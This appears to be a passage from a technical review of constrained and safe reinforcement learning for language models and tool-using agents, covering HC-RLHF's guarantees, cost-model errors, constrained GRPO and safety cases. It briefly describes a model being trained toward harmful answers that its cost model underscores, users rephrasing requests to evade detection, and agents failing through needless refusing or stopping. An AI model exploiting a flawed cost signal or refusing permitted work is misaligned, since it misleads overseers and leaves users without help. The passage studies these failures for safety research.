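HC-RLHF accounts for a much narrower kind of uncertainty than ActSafe or SOOPER, which allow for errors in the learned dynamics. It allows for sampling error in the prompts and answers but treats the cost model as exact. Dai and colleagues' cost models matched human rankings about 75% of the time, and their combined model correctly classified 86% of answers as safe or unsafe. Training also pushes the language model toward answers with low cost scores, including harmful answers that the cost model scores too low. A larger test set would make the estimate of the mean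 score more precise but would not reveal any of these errors.

Chittepu and colleagues also trained their cost model without the safety labels, so nothing fixes which score counts as zero. Because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, the model could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt and fit the comparisons equally well. The test certifies the mean score across prompts, which therefore depends partly on the constants that training happened to produce.

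The guarantee holds only if prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection, and that harmful prompts may become more common. The limit also applies to the mean cost, as in Safe RLHF. RAD, a 2026 method by some of the same researchers, instead constrains the whole distribution of costs.

### Training agents that use tools

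An agent that calls tools may take dozens of actions to finish a task, and some of its costs are easy to count. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) combines request budgets, accumulated delay and penalties for failure in one constrained problem. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) limits the number of tokens a model uses and adapts the budget for each prompt during training. It doesn't give the model the budget as an input, because every combination of prompt and budget would need its own trial runs.

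In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), tools have prices, and an answer receives its quality score, between 0 and 1, only if total spending stays within the budget. Maximising the average score doesn't enforce the budget as a hard constraint, although the paper calls it one. For example, a plan with a quality of 0.6 and a 10% risk of overspending averages 0.54, which is higher than the score of a plan with a quality of 0.5 that never overspends. According to the paper, training directly on this objective is impractical, partly because free-form tool arguments create so many possible actions. The paper's method instead uses a learned model of the tools to plan within the budget, without changing the agent's weights.

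Several recent systems that include costs in training use a constrained form of GRPO, a common training algorithm for language models. GRPO generates a group of answers to the same prompt and measures how many standard deviations each answer's score is from the group average. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that subtracting the costs, each weighted by a multiplier, from the reward before this normalization distorts the weights. Suppose the reward and two costs vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and both multipliers are 1. The combined score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3}$, so the second cost has an effective weight of 0.58. If the first multiplier rises to 3, the standard deviation becomes $\sqrt{11}$ and the second cost's effective weight falls to 0.30, although its own multiplier hasn't changed.

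The remedy is to standardise the reward and each cost separately and then combine them with the multipliers. Girgis and colleagues report that this kept agents closer to their constraints in a grid world, a driving benchmark and mathematical reasoning, and that the agents performed the tasks as well or better. Standardising still discards the size of the differences within a group, so two answers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 produce the same training signal as two with costs of 1 and 2.

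*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applies constrained GRPO to simulated clinical decisions, with one multiplier for safety and another for the cost of diagnosis. It also blocks any action that the environment does not permit. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a similar method for robots that follow spoken or written instructions and trains them inside a learned world model, so that unsafe attempts can be simulated.

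Other projects include safety in the reward and set no budget for it. *RUBAS* (2026) scores whole sequences of actions on helpfulness and on the safety of the tool use, tool arguments and final response. It reports better safety on several benchmarks with little loss of usefulness. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) also uses a composite reward, calculated by automated evaluators, to train the agent to decide when to check a step and when to refuse.

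### Which premises of safe exploration hold

The agent can measure the cost directly when it is tokens, requests or money, but for harm it relies on a learned score or an automated judge, both of which are subject to the errors described above.

Refusing seems to be a safe fallback for a chatbot, but it is less reliable once an agent has started to act. For example, an agent that stops after deleting an old database but before restoring the new one may do more damage than one that finishes. *AgentBoundary* (2026) defines a safe next action as one that avoids forbidden states and still leaves a way to complete the task. It counts needless refusing or stopping as a separate failure, so an agent can't get a good result by doing nothing.

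The safety guarantee of HC-RLHF does not cover the model an operator falls back on when the algorithm finds no solution. Under the theorem, "No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition, and Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the operator might then go back to the base model. That model may be unsafe. In the RePO experiments, 58% of answers from a Llama3.2-3B model with only supervised training were above the cost limit.

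Language model training is furthest from meeting the assumption of calibrated uncertainty. An ordinary cost model gives each answer a single score, with no error margin certain to contain the judgement people would reach. Without such margins, an agent can't use the tests in ActSafe or SOOPER to certify that an action is safe before taking it.

This matters more when agents train with tools that can affect the outside world, because they can then cause harm before any final test. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has since introduced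 safety cases.
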